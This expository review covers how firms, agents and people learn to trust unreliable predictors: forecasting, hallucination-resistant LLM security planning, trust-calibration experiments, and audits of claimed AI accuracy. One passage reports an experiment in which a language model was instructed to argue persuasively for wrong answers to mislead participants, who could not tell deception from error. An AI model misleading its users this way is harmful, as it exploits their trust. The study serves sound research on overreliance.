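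The feedback may be unreliable too. A supplier who receives too little will complain, but one who receives too much may keep quiet. If half the wrong payments bring no complaint, a predictor with a 16% error rate appears to have a rate of 8%. The firm would follow the predictor and lose 6 minutes per invoice indefinitely. None of the learning rules above would correct this, because they all assume that every wrong payment brings a complaint.

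Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2026) propose in *Learning to Trust Experience* that a learning system should monitor its own learning for signs of bad feedback, such as unstable behavior, and give less weight to experiences that seem to cause them. In their simulations with corrupted rewards, the system's trust in its experiences fell during the corruption and recovered gradually afterwards. They also found that a classifier's accuracy could recover after misleading early data while its internal signals still showed the effects of that data.

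They don't claim that the method works against an adversary who adapts to it, and in the classification tests they diagnosed the problem but didn't correct it. Consistently false feedback is a harder case than erratic feedback because it may cause no instability. For example, overpaid suppliers stay silent every month, so the firm would find those errors only by comparing a random sample of paid invoices with the originals.

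## Tests on recorded data and in simulation

Proofs cover the worst case, which may be rare. Researchers test how a rule performs in more ordinary cases by replaying it on records whose outcomes they know, or by running it in a simulation where they set the predictor's reliability.

### Ordering stock from doubtful forecasts

A shop orders stock every morning before it knows the day's demand. Each missing item costs the shop b, and each unsold item costs h. This is the newsvendor problem, and its classic solution is to order enough to cover demand with probability b/(b + h). If a missing item costs $7 and an unsold one costs $3, the order should cover demand on 70% of days. But the shop needs to know the distribution of demand, which may keep shifting.

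An, Li and colleagues (2023), in *The Nonstationary Newsvendor with (and without) Predictions*, give a shop a daily forecast of average demand and assume nothing about where it comes from. The accuracy of such a forecast is a matter of degree, so they add up its errors over T days and write the total as T^a. A forecast is nearly perfect when a = 0 and useless when a = 1.

A second number, v, describes how much average demand moves. An and colleagues add up the squared changes between turning points and write this total as T^v. A steady climb from 1 to 5 counts as 4², or 16, while four moves back and forth between 1 and 0 add up to 4.

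A shop without forecasts can average the demand of recent days. Averaging over more days reduces noise but makes the estimate slower to reflect changes in demand. The best length is about T^((1−v)/2) days. The regret then grows like T^((3+v)/4), and An and colleagues prove that no policy without forecasts can make it grow more slowly. A shop that always follows the forecasts has a regret of order T^a, so the forecasts are worth following if a is below (3+v)/4. Over 10,000 days with v = 0, this means a total forecast error below about 1,000 items, or 0.1 a day, if one ignores the constants.

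#### When to stop following

The shop doesn't know a, so An and colleagues' policy tests the forecasts as it goes:

1. Follow the forecast each day.
2. Calculate the moving average as well, and add the difference between it and the forecast to a running total.
3. If the total reaches (g√(log T) + √κ + 1) × T^((3+v)/4), switch to the moving average for good.

Here g and κ are tuning constants. With both set to 1 and v = 0, a shop that orders daily for a year would use a 20-day average and stop following the forecasts once the total reached about 370 items, or roughly one a day.

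The moving average's total error is very unlikely to exceed the first two terms of the threshold. If the running total exceeds all three terms combined, the forecasts must have contributed an error of at least T^((3+v)/4), so they are no better than the average. If the total stays below the threshold, the forecasts can't have been much worse than the average would have been. The policy's regret is therefore on the order of the smaller of T^((3+v)/4) and T^a, up to a factor of √(log T). No policy can achieve a better rate, even when a is known.

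The policy needs v to set the threshold. A large gap can mean that the forecasts are bad or that demand is changing too fast for the average to keep up. An and colleagues state that if the shop knows neither v nor a, no policy can guarantee a regret below the larger of the two terms. They conclude that forecasts can't help in the worst case, because a shop can keep its regret to that larger term by ignoring them.

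That conclusion looks too strong. The shop sees each day's demand, so it knows what both approaches would have cost. It could use exponential weights to choose between the forecasts and another of An and colleagues' policies, a moving average that adjusts its length without knowing v. The regret against the better approach would be of order √T, much smaller than the T^(3/4) or more that the moving average alone can cost. An and colleagues' formal proposition shows only that every policy has some bad case, which could be one where the two approaches are about equally good.

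#### What the policy cost

An and colleagues illustrate the policy with two Rossmann drugstores. They forecast customer numbers for both stores in the same way and for the same months, but the forecasts explained 88% of the variation at one store and 11% at the other.

| Store | Ignoring forecasts | Always following | The policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good forecasts | $28,303 | $14,454 | $14,454 |
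| Bad forecasts | $23,460 | $35,600 | $23,899 |

At the second store, the policy cost $439 more than ignoring the forecasts from the start, and $11,701 less than following them throughout.

The full tests used daily customer numbers from 1,115 Rossmann stores, web traffic for Wikipedia in nine languages, and visitor numbers at 185 Japanese restaurants. Four common forecasting methods supplied the predictions. An and colleagues measured the policy's result as a gap, which is 0 if the policy cost as little as the cheaper of the two simple approaches and 1 if it cost as much as the more expensive one. Choosing between the two approaches by coin toss gives an average gap of 0.5.

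| Data | Test cases | Average gap where following was cheaper | Average gap where ignoring was cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rossmann | 1,000 | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| Wikipedia | 2,880 | 0.40 | 0.07 |
| Restaurants | 740 | 0.10 | 0.39 |

The policy beat the coin toss in all six groups but did poorly in two, Wikipedia and restaurants. On Wikipedia, false alarms often made it stop using useful forecasts, and it can't start using them again. The restaurant result can be explained by the short length of the tests. An and colleagues made the policy follow the forecasts for the first 20 days, because early forecasts are unstable, and the restaurant tests lasted only 100 days. If bad forecasts added the same cost every day, those 20 days alone would account for a gap of 0.20.

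Gaps near 1 occurred mainly where the two approaches cost nearly the same, so they are less serious than they sound. The policy did best where the two costs differed most.

A manager who knew that forecasts usually did badly at Rossmann could have done better by always ignoring them than by using the policy. Ignoring the forecasts was cheaper in 827 of the 1,000 cases, so always doing so gives an average gap of about 0.17, compared with 0.28 for the policy. (For the restaurants, the paper's text and a figure caption disagree about which approach did better in 476 of the 740 cases.) But the policy doesn't require knowing how well the forecasts usually do, and it avoids the cases where ignoring them is a costly mistake.

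The policy in these tests also differs a little from the one in the proof. An and colleagues calculated v from demand before the test period, so the shop had only an estimate of v. They also set both tuning constants to 1, although the proof requires g to be large enough.

### An agent that learns whom to trust

The newsvendor policy never returns to a forecaster it has abandoned. *Learning to Trust* (Asmar and Kochenderfer, 2025) uses two standard simulations to test an agent that keeps revising its trust. In Tag, the agent chases an opponent whose position it has to infer. In RockSample, a robot uses an unreliable sensor to look for valuable rocks.

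A suggester recommends an action at each step. It chooses each action with a probability proportional to

exp(ρ × value of the action),

where ρ measures its reliability. Suppose three actions are worth 5, 4 and 3. At ρ = 0, the suggester picks at random. At ρ = 1, it recommends the best action 67% of the time, the second 24% and the worst 9%. At ρ = 5, it recommends the best one more than 99% of the time.

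The agent doesn't know ρ, so it considers the values 0, 1, 2, 5 and 10. It keeps a probability for every combination of ρ and the state of the world, and updates them all with Bayes' rule. A suggestion that fits what the agent has already observed raises the probability of a high ρ, and an odd one lowers it. Each suggestion also changes the agent's beliefs about the world, and changes them more if ρ is probably high. The agent therefore learns about the suggester without anyone telling it which suggestions were right.

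#### Fixed reliability

The table shows the average reward per game, where higher is better. The RockSample version has eight rocks.

| Agent | Tag, true ρ = 1 | Tag, true ρ = 5 | RockSample, true ρ = 1 | RockSample, true ρ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores suggestions | −10.7 | −10.7 | 21.6 | 21.6 |
| Follows without modeling reliability | −13.7 | −3.3 | 12.4 | 27.6 |
| Assumes ρ = 5 | −9.7 | −2.8 | 15.0 | 27.9 |
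| Assumes ρ = 1 | −8.0 | −3.9 | 23.6 | 26.9 |
| Learns ρ | −8.0 | −2.8 | 23.6 | 27.8 |

The learning agent scored within 0.1 of one that knew ρ. In RockSample, overestimating ρ did more harm than underestimating it. An agent that mistook a poor suggester for a good one lost 8.6 points and did much worse than if it had ignored the suggestions, while one that made the opposite mistake lost only 1.0. An agent that can't learn ρ should therefore assume it is low.

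#### Changing reliability

Asmar and Kochenderfer then changed ρ at set times during a long series of Tag games. The agent that always assumed ρ = 5 did well while the true value was 2 or more and badly when it was 0 or 1. They also compared two learning agents, one that assumed ρ never changes and one that assumed a 5% chance of a change at every step. When the suggestions became worse, the agent that allowed for changes recovered quickly and came close to the best possible result. The other kept trusting bad suggestions for longer, like the invoice firm that believed its predictor's error rate was fixed.

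An agent that expects change does slightly worse when nothing changes. At 5% per step, it forgets most of what it has learned about the suggester within about 33 steps, roughly the length of one game. In RockSample with a constant ρ of 1, it earned 23.3, compared with 23.6 for the agent that assumed no change.

#### Paying for advice

In another set of tests, the agent received a suggestion only if it asked. In Tag, asking used up a turn. With a suggester that picked at random, the agent that assumed ρ = 5 asked about 22 times per game and scored −15.0. The learning agent that assumed no change asked once every three games and scored −11.3, close to the −10.8 scored by never asking. The learning agent that expected changes kept asking, nearly six times per game, and scored −12.6.

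In a version of RockSample that deducted one point for each request for a suggestion, neither learning agent ever asked for one, even when the suggester was nearly perfect. With that suggester, an agent that assumed ρ = 5 scored 11.8, while an agent that ignored suggestions scored 10.2. Asmar and Kochenderfer consider it rational that the learning agents never asked, because their initial beliefs didn't make a suggestion worth losing a point. But an agent that never asks can't correct those beliefs, like the invoice firm that ignored its first reading.

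#### How far the model carries

These tests favor the learning agent in some ways. It knows the formula that generates the suggestions, and in the fixed-reliability tests the true ρ was always on its list. The formula also makes disastrous suggestions rarer than slightly bad ones. A hallucinating system has no such tendency, because its suggestion may suit a completely different situation.

In one test, on Tag, the suggester did not follow the formula. It gave only a rough direction, and only when the opponent was near a wall and the agent wasn't. The learning agents scored −7.4 and −7.5, much better than without suggestions. But an agent that assumed ρ = 5 also scored −7.5, so most of the benefit came from using the suggestions rather than from learning.

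### Planning the recovery from a cyberattack

After a cyberattack, operators have to contain it, assess the damage, preserve evidence, remove the attacker, harden the system and restore service. In *Incident Response Planning Using a Lightweight Large Language Model with Reduced Hallucination*, Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu (2025) have a language model read the security logs and propose these actions one at a time. They call an action hallucinated if it doesn't bring recovery closer, for example patching a vulnerability that the system doesn't have.

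The model proposes three candidate actions at each step and simulates how the recovery might continue after each one. The planner then picks the candidate with the shortest predicted recovery. This can go wrong if all three candidates are hallucinations, or if the model's simulations make a hallucination look useful.

#### Estimating the hallucination probability

To bound the first risk, Hammar and colleagues sample L actions from the model, check each one and calculate the share that are hallucinations. The true hallucination probability γ exceeds this share by ε or more with a probability of at most

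e^(−2ε²L).

The study used 30 sampled actions and a confidence level of 99%, which gives a margin of error (ε) of about 28 percentage points. If 3 of the 30 actions were hallucinations, the true hallucination rate (γ) could be as high as 38%. An exact binomial bound would lower that limit to about 30%. To reduce ε to 5 points, someone would have to check 921 actions.

If the candidates err independently, all three are hallucinations with probability γ³, which is 0.1% when γ is 10%. Hammar and colleagues conclude that more candidates can make this risk as small as desired. But the same model generates all three from the same logs, so they may not err independently. If every candidate is a hallucination in one incident in ten and none is in the rest, γ is still 10%, but so is the probability that all three are hallucinations, and adding candidates does not reduce it.

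The planner must also recognize a useful candidate when there is one. Hammar and colleagues prove that it will if every useful action shortens the expected recovery by more than

2ηJ(J′ + 1),

where J is the longest expected recovery, J′ is the longest that the model predicts, and η is the total error in the model's probabilities for what happens next. This is a demanding condition. If J and J′ are both 13 steps and each useful action saves one step, η has to be below 0.3 percentage points. The proof also assumes enough simulated runs to average out chance, while the tests used three per candidate.

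In the tests, the share of hallucinated actions stayed below the theoretical bound. However, it fell roughly linearly as the number of candidates grew, while the bound falls exponentially. Hammar and colleagues suspect that three simulated runs were too few. Candidates that make the same mistakes would have a similar effect.

The planner was tested on 25 recorded incidents from four public datasets. Its underlying model was a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, trained further on 68,000 mostly synthetic examples. The planner needed 13.5 actions on average to recover a system, with unnecessary actions counted twice. Gemini 2.5, the best of three much larger models from 2025, needed 16.2. Without the simulated futures, the small model needed 20.9, and without the extra training it needed 25.7. The planner's lead was smaller on complete failures, which occurred in 3.0% of its attempts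 and 3.3% of Gemini's.

#### Abstaining when the candidates disagree

The next planner can also decline to act. Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu (2026), in *Hallucination-Resistant Security Planning with a Large Language Model*, again have the model propose three actions and predict the remaining recovery time after each. The planner gives the three predictions a consistency score of

exp(−0.9 × the variance of the predicted times),

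which is 1 if they all agree. If the score is 0.9 or less, the planner abstains and collects feedback on the action it would have chosen. The feedback could come from an expert or from a digital twin, a simulated copy of the network. The model reads the feedback and proposes three new actions. The threshold is strict. Predictions of 6, 6 and 7 steps score only 0.82, so the planner abstains.

Hammar and colleagues chose the threshold with conformal calibration. They collected and hand-checked 100 sets of candidates from which the planner would have picked a hallucinated action. For a 5% limit, the threshold is the 96th-lowest score among these sets. If a new hallucinated case comes from the same distribution, its score is equally likely to take any of the 101 places in the ranking, so the probability that it exceeds the threshold is at most 5/101.

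This bounds how often the planner acts when its choice is a hallucination. The share of hallucinations among the actions it takes can be much higher, because that share also depends on γ and on how often good choices pass. Suppose 30% of the choices are hallucinations and 5% of those pass. If half of the good choices pass, about 4% of the actions taken are hallucinations. If only 5% of the good choices pass, the share is still 30%, so abstaining has only caused delay.

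For the guarantee to hold, the 100 calibration cases and the new case must also be independent draws from the same distribution, and the person who checked the calibration cases must have been right. Feedback weakens the first condition because it lengthens the prompt from which the model proposes its next candidates. Those candidates may agree with each other more often than candidates did in the calibration cases, whether or not they are right.

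A second theorem bounds the regret of a model that learns from feedback at order √(nK ln K) after K rounds, where n is the number of possible actions. The proof assumes that the model chooses each action with exactly the probability a Bayesian would assign to that action being the best, and that the feedback is an unbiased number. In the tests, however, the feedback was a written explanation of why the action would or wouldn't work. Regret stopped growing after about eight rounds, which fits the theorem but doesn't confirm its assumptions.

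On the same 25 incidents, this planner needed 12.0 actions on average, compared with 13.5 for the earlier one. Abstaining reduced the hallucination probability from 6% to 2%. The planner asked for feedback 2.24 times on average, and about half of these requests were unnecessary. Recovery time counts only the actions in the final plan, so it leaves out the time spent getting feedback. The comparison with Gemini's 16.2 may therefore overstate the planner's advantage, because that figure is unchanged from the earlier study, in which no model received feedback.

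### Known answers and complete feedback

In all of these tests, the researchers knew the right answers. An and colleagues had the full record of demand, and one day's order did not affect the next day's demand, so they could calculate exactly what every other policy would have cost. Asmar and Kochenderfer set ρ themselves. Hammar and colleagues wrote the correct recovery plans using details of each attack, such as its timeline and the attacker's address, which an operator may not have during an incident. Tests like these can show that one rule performs better than another on the same cases, or that a proof's assumptions fail in practice, as they did for the sampling planner.

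The results may not carry over when feedback is incomplete. An and colleagues acknowledge that shops often see only their sales, which stop when the stock runs out. Suppose a shop follows a forecast of 50 and orders 50 a day, but true demand is 80. It sells 50, so the moving average of sales soon settles at 50. The running total then stops growing, and the shop keeps following a forecast that loses it 30 sales a day.

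In a real incident, nobody sees how the recovery would have gone with a different action, so an operator can't easily tell a hallucinated step from a useful one that happened to fail. Hammar and colleagues recommend that a person check most of the planner's actions before execution, and they suggest trials with working security operators as a next step.

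## Experiments with people: how users judge an AI's accuracy

For most predictors, a person sees the output and decides whether to use it. That person seldom calculates a probability distribution for the error rate. Psychologists, computer scientists and economists have run experiments on how people judge an AI's accuracy and whether they rely on it less when it is often wrong.

These experiments measure reliance, which is behavior such as how often people change their own answer to match the AI's, and reported trust, which people rate on a questionnaire. The two are easy to confuse, and neither shows whether people's decisions got better.

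### Stated and observed accuracy

Users may know a model's stated accuracy, which its maker measured on test data, and its observed accuracy, which is the share of predictions they have seen that were correct. Yin, Vaughan and Wallach (2019), in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, varied both in large randomized experiments with laypeople. Both affected trust, measured by reliance and ratings, and the effect of stated accuracy could change once participants had seen the model make predictions.

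People also notice large differences in accuracy. *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019) compared classifiers with accuracies of 3%, 76% and 97%, each with explanations of varying faithfulness. No version of a less accurate classifier ranked above any version of a more accurate one in how much people relied on it.

When feedback is scarce, users can still compare the AI's answers with their own. *Dynamic Trust Calibration Using Contextual Bandits* (Henrique and Santos, 2025) cites a 2021 study by Lu and Yin, which found that agreement between the two strongly influences how much people rely on the AI when they know little about its accuracy.

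Agreement with an AI is a good guide to its accuracy only for users who are usually right themselves. If the questions have two possible answers and mistakes are independent, a user who is right 90% of the time agrees with a 95% accurate AI on 86% of questions and with a 60% accurate one on 58%. A user who is right 55% of the time agrees with the same two AIs on 54.5% and 51% of questions, and would need about 800 comparisons to notice the difference. As with two predictors, shared mistakes would make the AI look more accurate than it is.

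People may not know which kind of user they are. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) asked participants 30 deliberately difficult questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts. Of the answers they gave with at least 90% confidence, 45% were wrong.

### Five conversations with an adviser

Jones and colleagues then let each participant discuss five of these questions with a language model. The model argued for whichever answer the researchers had assigned to it, and participants could change their own answer afterwards. The instructions warned that the model might not always be correct. In the first four conversations, the model was right every time, half the time or never. In the fifth, it always argued against the participant's answer, and the researchers recorded how many participants switched. Some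 participants saw the correct answer after every conversation, and others never did.

The first three experiments had 123, 128 and 420 participants, all undergraduates. The third also tested one-line hints in place of conversations.

| Experiment | Participants' confidence before the fifth question | Correct answers shown? | Switched after four right answers from the AI | Switched after four wrong ones |
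|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, conversation | 21% | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| 2, conversation | 23% | No | 90% | 89% |
| 3, conversation | 95% | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| 3, conversation | 95% | No | 38% | 48% |
| 3, hint | 95% | Yes | 25% | 6% |
| 3, hint | 95% | No | 19% | 16% |

With feedback, participants relied much less on an adviser that had always been wrong, but without feedback the adviser's record made no significant difference. Participants relied less on hints overall, but the pattern was the same. This suggests that people can learn whether a source is reliable without a conversation, which mainly makes the advice more persuasive.

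These participants couldn't judge the adviser by how often it agreed with them. Jones and colleagues chose the first four questions so that each participant had answered two correctly and two incorrectly, so the adviser agreed with two of the four answers whether it was always right or always wrong. Outside the laboratory, agreement would be a more useful clue for users who are usually right. Jones and colleagues cite two earlier experiments with numerical or simple advice, in which people recognized better advisers without feedback.

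Participants resisted some individual errors. In the third experiment's first four conversations without feedback, the adviser persuaded 81% of those who disagreed with it when it was right and 48% when it was wrong. Yet this resistance didn't make them warier of the adviser on the fifth question, which suggests that doubting one answer and estimating an error rate are separate skills. Resistance to errors also depended on how confident participants were. Across the four experiments, arguing for the truth rather than a falsehood gave the language model almost no advantage in persuading participants who were 50% confident, but an advantage of about 17 percentage points with those who were 90% confident.

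#### Good news and bad news

Even with feedback, participants in the first experiment reacted too weakly to errors. Someone who starts with a uniform prior and sees the AI get four out of four answers wrong should give its next answer a 1/6 chance of being right. On a two-option question, that is a good reason to keep one's own answer, but 61% switched to the AI's. Their low confidence explains part of this, since Jones and colleagues estimate that people this unsure would switch about 40% of the time by chance.

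In the third experiment by Jones and colleagues, good and bad news about a language model's accuracy had about equal effects on reliance. Compared with no feedback, feedback on four right answers raised the share of participants who switched from 38% to 67%, and feedback on four wrong answers lowered it from 48% to 21%. This doesn't fit well with the theory of ambiguous signals, which predicts that a cautious person reacts more strongly to bad news than to good, or with Jones and colleagues' conclusion that trust in language models starts high and that people lose it rather than gain it. In their first two experiments, good news could hardly have raised reliance, because 90% of participants switched without it.

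A fourth experiment, with 263 decision makers recruited online and GPT-5 or another participant as the adviser, supports the same conclusion. In the planned comparison, reliance on a language model with a perfect record rose from 83% in the first conversation to 90% in the last, which was not a significant increase. But in most of those first conversations the model argued for the truth, which made it easier for the model to persuade people. The rise was significant, from 74% to 90%, when the last conversation was compared with first conversations in which the model was equally likely to be wrong.

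Feedback also shows people how reliable their own judgment is. Participants who saw the correct answers learned that they had been confidently wrong on two of the first four questions. Some of their added reliance on a good adviser may therefore reflect lower confidence in themselves.

In the fourth experiment, a language model with a perfect record persuaded 90% of participants, compared with 55% for one that had been right half the time. Human advisers with the same records persuaded 51% and 45%, which was not a significant difference. This may be because human advisers often gave poor explanations even for right answers, and so got less credit for them.

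#### Ratings and behavior

Participants' ratings of the advisers did not fully match their behavior. In the first experiment, they rated the adviser that was always wrong at 2.5 out of 7 for reliability, but most still followed it on the last question. In the second, which gave no feedback, they rated how often each adviser made incorrect statements at 3.0 for the one that was always right and 4.0 for the one that was always wrong, but followed both equally often. A researcher who saw only the questionnaire would have concluded that people could tell good advisers from bad ones without feedback.

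Participants also couldn't tell honest error from deception. The adviser that was always wrong was following instructions to mislead them, not making mistakes, but they gave it almost the same score for being mistaken (5.7) as for having such instructions (5.9). An AI that works against its users calls for different precautions than an inaccurate one.

### From one failure to a general verdict

People have more practice judging other people than judging AI systems. A person who fails an easy sum is probably bad at math. *Human Learning about AI* (Dreyfuss and Raux, 2024) finds that people make the same kind of inference about AI, which the paper calls human projection.

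Researchers took 414 multiple-choice math problems from international school tests and defined a problem's difficulty as the share of adults who got it wrong. The August 2023 version of ChatGPT solved 82% of the problems, compared with 67% for the adults. Then 911 participants estimated the chance that ChatGPT had solved each of ten problems, with a bonus for accuracy. Their estimates fell from about 90% for the easiest problems to about 65% for the hardest, although ChatGPT's actual success rate was roughly 80% at every level of difficulty.

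Participants then saw ChatGPT's answer to another problem and revised an earlier estimate. A wrong answer lowered the estimate by about 5 percentage points more if the problem was easy for people than if it was hard. A correct answer raised it by about 13 points more if the problem was hard than if it was easy.

#### An error on a clean invoice

Suppose the invoice firm is 99% sure that its predictor has an error rate of 2% rather than 30%. Half its invoices are clean prints and half are smudged. The predictor then misreads a clean print that any clerk could read.

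If the predictor's errors are unrelated to what clerks find difficult, both rates apply equally to clean and smudged invoices. One error divides the 99 to 1 odds in favor of the low rate by 15, so the firm should now be 87% sure of the low rate. The mean error rate is then 5.7%, which is below the break-even threshold of 10%, so the firm should keep following the predictor.

Now suppose the manager judges the predictor as if it were a clerk. A good clerk misreads 0.2% of clean prints and 3.8% of smudged ones, and a bad clerk misreads 20% and 40%. The averages are still 2% and 30%, but a bad clerk is now 100 times as likely as a good one to misread a clean print. After such a mistake, the manager's confidence in the low rate drops to 50% and their mean estimate of the error rate rises to 16%. The firm stops using the predictor and loses an average saving of 4.3 minutes per invoice. If the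 mistake had been on a smudged invoice, the manager's mean estimate would have been 4.7%, and they would have kept using the predictor.

The manager's reasoning would be correct if the predictor made more errors on smudged invoices, as many systems might. Projection misleads people only to the extent that an AI's errors follow a different pattern from a person's.

#### More feedback, and a different presentation

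In another experiment by Dreyfuss and Raux, 117 participants made 60 decisions about whether to give a math problem to a person or to an AI. After each decision they learned whether their choice had solved the problem. The AI solved 66% of the problems, whether easy or hard, while people solved 78% of the easy ones and 23% of the hard ones, so the best policy was to use people for easy problems and the AI for hard ones.

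For half the participants, the AI had a name and typed out its answers like a person. Of this group, 34% ended up using it for everything and 55% chose the best policy. Among those who saw the AI as a neutral "black box", 15% used it for everything and 73% chose the best policy. The loss from using the AI for everything was modest, with an average of 13.2 correct answers out of 20, compared with 14.4 under the best policy.

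Dreyfuss and Raux also showed about 900 parents and expecting parents real errors by a chatbot that gives parenting advice. Other parents had rated the answers as equally useless, but some were near misses and others were bizarre. If a user asks which car seat to buy, for example, advice on where to install one is a near miss, and a comparison of baby foods is bizarre. Afterwards, 49% of those who saw near misses chose a link to the chatbot over a link to parenting articles, compared with 39% of those who saw bizarre errors. Only about 15 people in the near-miss group (3.3%) and 6 in the bizarre-error group (1.3%) later used the chatbot.

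Most of the chatbot's answers were very useful, but the parents didn't know that, so the bizarre errors gave them a misleading impression of it. The experiment doesn't show how many good answers it would take to correct that impression.

#### When the better model makes more mistakes in use

Beliefs about accuracy also determine which tasks people give to an AI. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) study how people infer from one answer how a model will do on other questions, which they call the "human generalization function". They collected 18,972 examples across 79 kinds of task. In each, an online participant estimated the chance that an unnamed model would answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and could then revise the estimate. When the two questions were paired at random, the estimate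 usually didn't change.

Vafa and colleagues measure a model's performance in use as

Σ h(x) t(x),

where h(x) is the share of use that people give to question x, and t(x) is 1 if the model answers it correctly and 0 otherwise. Because h depends on what people believe about the model, a model that knows more can perform worse.

In their example, one model can do only arithmetic, and another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. Users see that the first is limited and give it only arithmetic, so it is always right. They see the second solve advanced problems and trust it with all three kinds of math. If they use it equally for each, it is wrong a third of the time.

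Vafa and colleagues trained a model on the survey data to predict how people generalize, then used it to compare language models. Larger models did better on the questions people would choose for them when mistakes did little harm. But when mistakes did serious harm, the largest models, such as GPT-4, could do worse, because people became overconfident after a short interaction. The comparison used simulated users, so it shows a risk but doesn't measure the harm to real users. The result also means that an error rate measured on a fixed set of questions may not apply to the questions people ask.

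### Which remedies help?

The simplest remedy is to tell users how accurate the system is. In an experiment on detecting deception, *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (2018) found that any accuracy figure raised trust in the machine, even 50%, no better than a coin toss. Restating the figure as a frequency, such as "right in 5 cases out of 10", almost removed the effect. A follow-up, *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?* (2020), found that an accuracy statement and guidelines did not significantly increase trust, though people did trust correct predictions more than incorrect ones. Given these mixed results, a firm shouldn't expect an accuracy figure alone to make users rely on the system the right amount.

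A system can also show its confidence in each prediction. Henrique and Santos report that Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) found that this method improved the calibration of users' trust but did not improve performance. This may be because knowing which predictions to doubt helps only users who can replace them with better ones. If the AI is right on 60% of the cases it marks as doubtful and the user is also right on 60% of them, the user gains nothing by overruling it.

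Feedback on outcomes has the clearest effect on reliance, but it doesn't always improve decisions. On the fifth and final question of Jones and colleagues' third experiment, every participant started with the right answer and the adviser argued for the wrong one. Feedback made participants harder to mislead if their adviser had been wrong on every earlier question, and easier to mislead if it had been right on all of them. Averaged over both groups, 44% gave up the right answer with feedback and 43% without it. This result depends on a final question designed to mislead participants, and feedback should help when an adviser's error rate stays the same.

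Some systems invite users to correct errors. In *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust* (2020), participants who corrected an image-detection system reported less trust in it than those who only watched, perhaps because correcting errors draws attention to them. Whether the system's accuracy rose, fell or stayed the same had no significant effect on trust.

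#### A system that advises when to trust

Henrique and Santos propose a trust indicator that learns from past decisions. It uses a contextual bandit, a bandit algorithm that also takes account of the facts of each case. For each decision, the indicator works as follows:

1. It takes the facts of the case, the AI's opinion, the person's opinion and the decision they are about to make together.
2. From these it estimates which opinion would earn the highest reward.
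3. It marks each opinion that matches this estimate as one to trust and the others as ones to distrust.
4. Once the outcome is known, it updates its estimates.

They measure poor calibration by the regret against somebody who always follows the best opinion.

In recorded data from three earlier studies of people working with AI, following the indicator would have earned 10 to 38% more reward than the participants earned. But no participant saw the indicator, so the comparison assumes that people would follow its recommendations, even though they wouldn't know its error rate either. The indicator also needs data on the outcomes of decisions, which users could use to improve their own judgment.

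### From online tasks to professional work

*Misplaced Trust* (2020) concludes that people trust machine recommendations when they shouldn't. It also acknowledges that its participants judged online scenarios without real consequences, and that the researchers couldn't tell whether participants were paying attention. Jones and colleagues didn't pay participants for right answers, and each participant had five short conversations in a single session. A professional may use the same system hundreds of times and be liable for mistakes. Responsibility could make professionals more careful, but a heavy workload or a long run of correct outputs could make them less so.

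The feedback also differs, because Jones and colleagues' participants saw the correct answer immediately and unambiguously, whereas a doctor may learn the outcome months later, for only some patients, and after other treatments have affected it. Without feedback, reliance in these experiments didn't follow accuracy at all. With partial or delayed feedback, the result might fall anywhere between those for no feedback and full feedback.

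Knowing the subject doesn't seem to solve the problem. In Jones and colleagues' first three experiments, students who considered themselves knowledgeable about a subject were no harder to mislead about it than other students. Students who enjoyed effortful thinking were harder to mislead. But only 3% of the self-ratings were "advanced", so the experiments are weak evidence about experts. Dreyfuss and Raux cite two 2023 studies of professionals. Agarwal and colleagues found that radiologists who received high-quality AI predictions didn't become more accurate, because they gave the predictions the wrong weight. Dell'Acqua and colleagues found that consultants with access to GPT-4 did worse when they misjudged whether a task was within the model's abilities.

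## Observation of deployed systems: claimed and measured error rates

Participants in these experiments had to judge an AI from a handful of answers, but a firm that buys a predictor usually gets an accuracy figure from the maker. Outsiders have measured the accuracy of several such products, and some of their results were far from the makers' figures.

### Tested on one kind of text, sold for another

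Workado, an American company, sold a detector that labels text as human-written or AI-generated. According to a notice in the Federal Register (2025), the company claimed over 98% accuracy on all types of text from programs such as ChatGPT and Claude. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged that independent testing found 53% accuracy on general-purpose content, an error rate of 47% rather than the less than 2% that customers would have expected.

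The FTC's explanation is that the detector's model was trained on abstracts of scholarly articles, while customers typically submitted marketing copy and other plain text. Truth in Advertising's *2025 Deceptive Ad Trends* quotes the complaint as saying that Workado never tested whether the detector was equally accurate on such text. The claimed 98% accuracy may have been about right for academic writing.

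Truth in Advertising describes the test result slightly differently, as the share of AI-generated texts that the detector recognized. A detector that classifies 53% of all texts correctly is hardly better than a coin toss, but one that recognizes 53% of AI-generated texts and never flags human-written text would be quite useful.

### What counts as an error

LexisNexis advertised its research tool for lawyers, Lexis+ AI, as delivering "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". An executive at its competitor Thomson Reuters claimed that the method behind Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research reduced hallucinations "to nearly zero". Both tools retrieve legal documents and then have a language model write an answer from them. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024) tested both tools in spring 2024 with 202 preregistered questions. An answer counted as hallucinated if it contained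 a false statement or cited a source that didn't support it. By that definition, Lexis+ AI hallucinated on about 17% of the questions and Westlaw's tool on a third.

LexisNexis's claim could still be true, because it covers only the links. When a user asked Lexis+ AI about notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who never existed, the tool linked to a real case that another judge had decided. Magesh and colleagues point out that if only the links count, a tool that cited *Brown v. Board of Education* in reply to every question would be hallucination-free. In Law360's *Nearly 1 In 5 Queries Cause Legal AI Tools To Hallucinate*, LexisNexis said its own data suggested a much lower rate.

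The measured rates are also uncertain. With 202 questions, a rate of 17% has a 95% margin of error of about ±5 percentage points. A second grader, who couldn't see the first grades, reached a different verdict on about 15% of a sample of 48 answers.

Answer length also affects the measured hallucination rate, because one false statement makes a whole answer count as hallucinated. Westlaw's answers averaged 350 words and Lexis+ AI's averaged 219. If errors were spread evenly over the words, Lexis+ AI's rate would rise from 17% to about 26% with 350-word answers, so length could explain roughly half the difference between the two tools.

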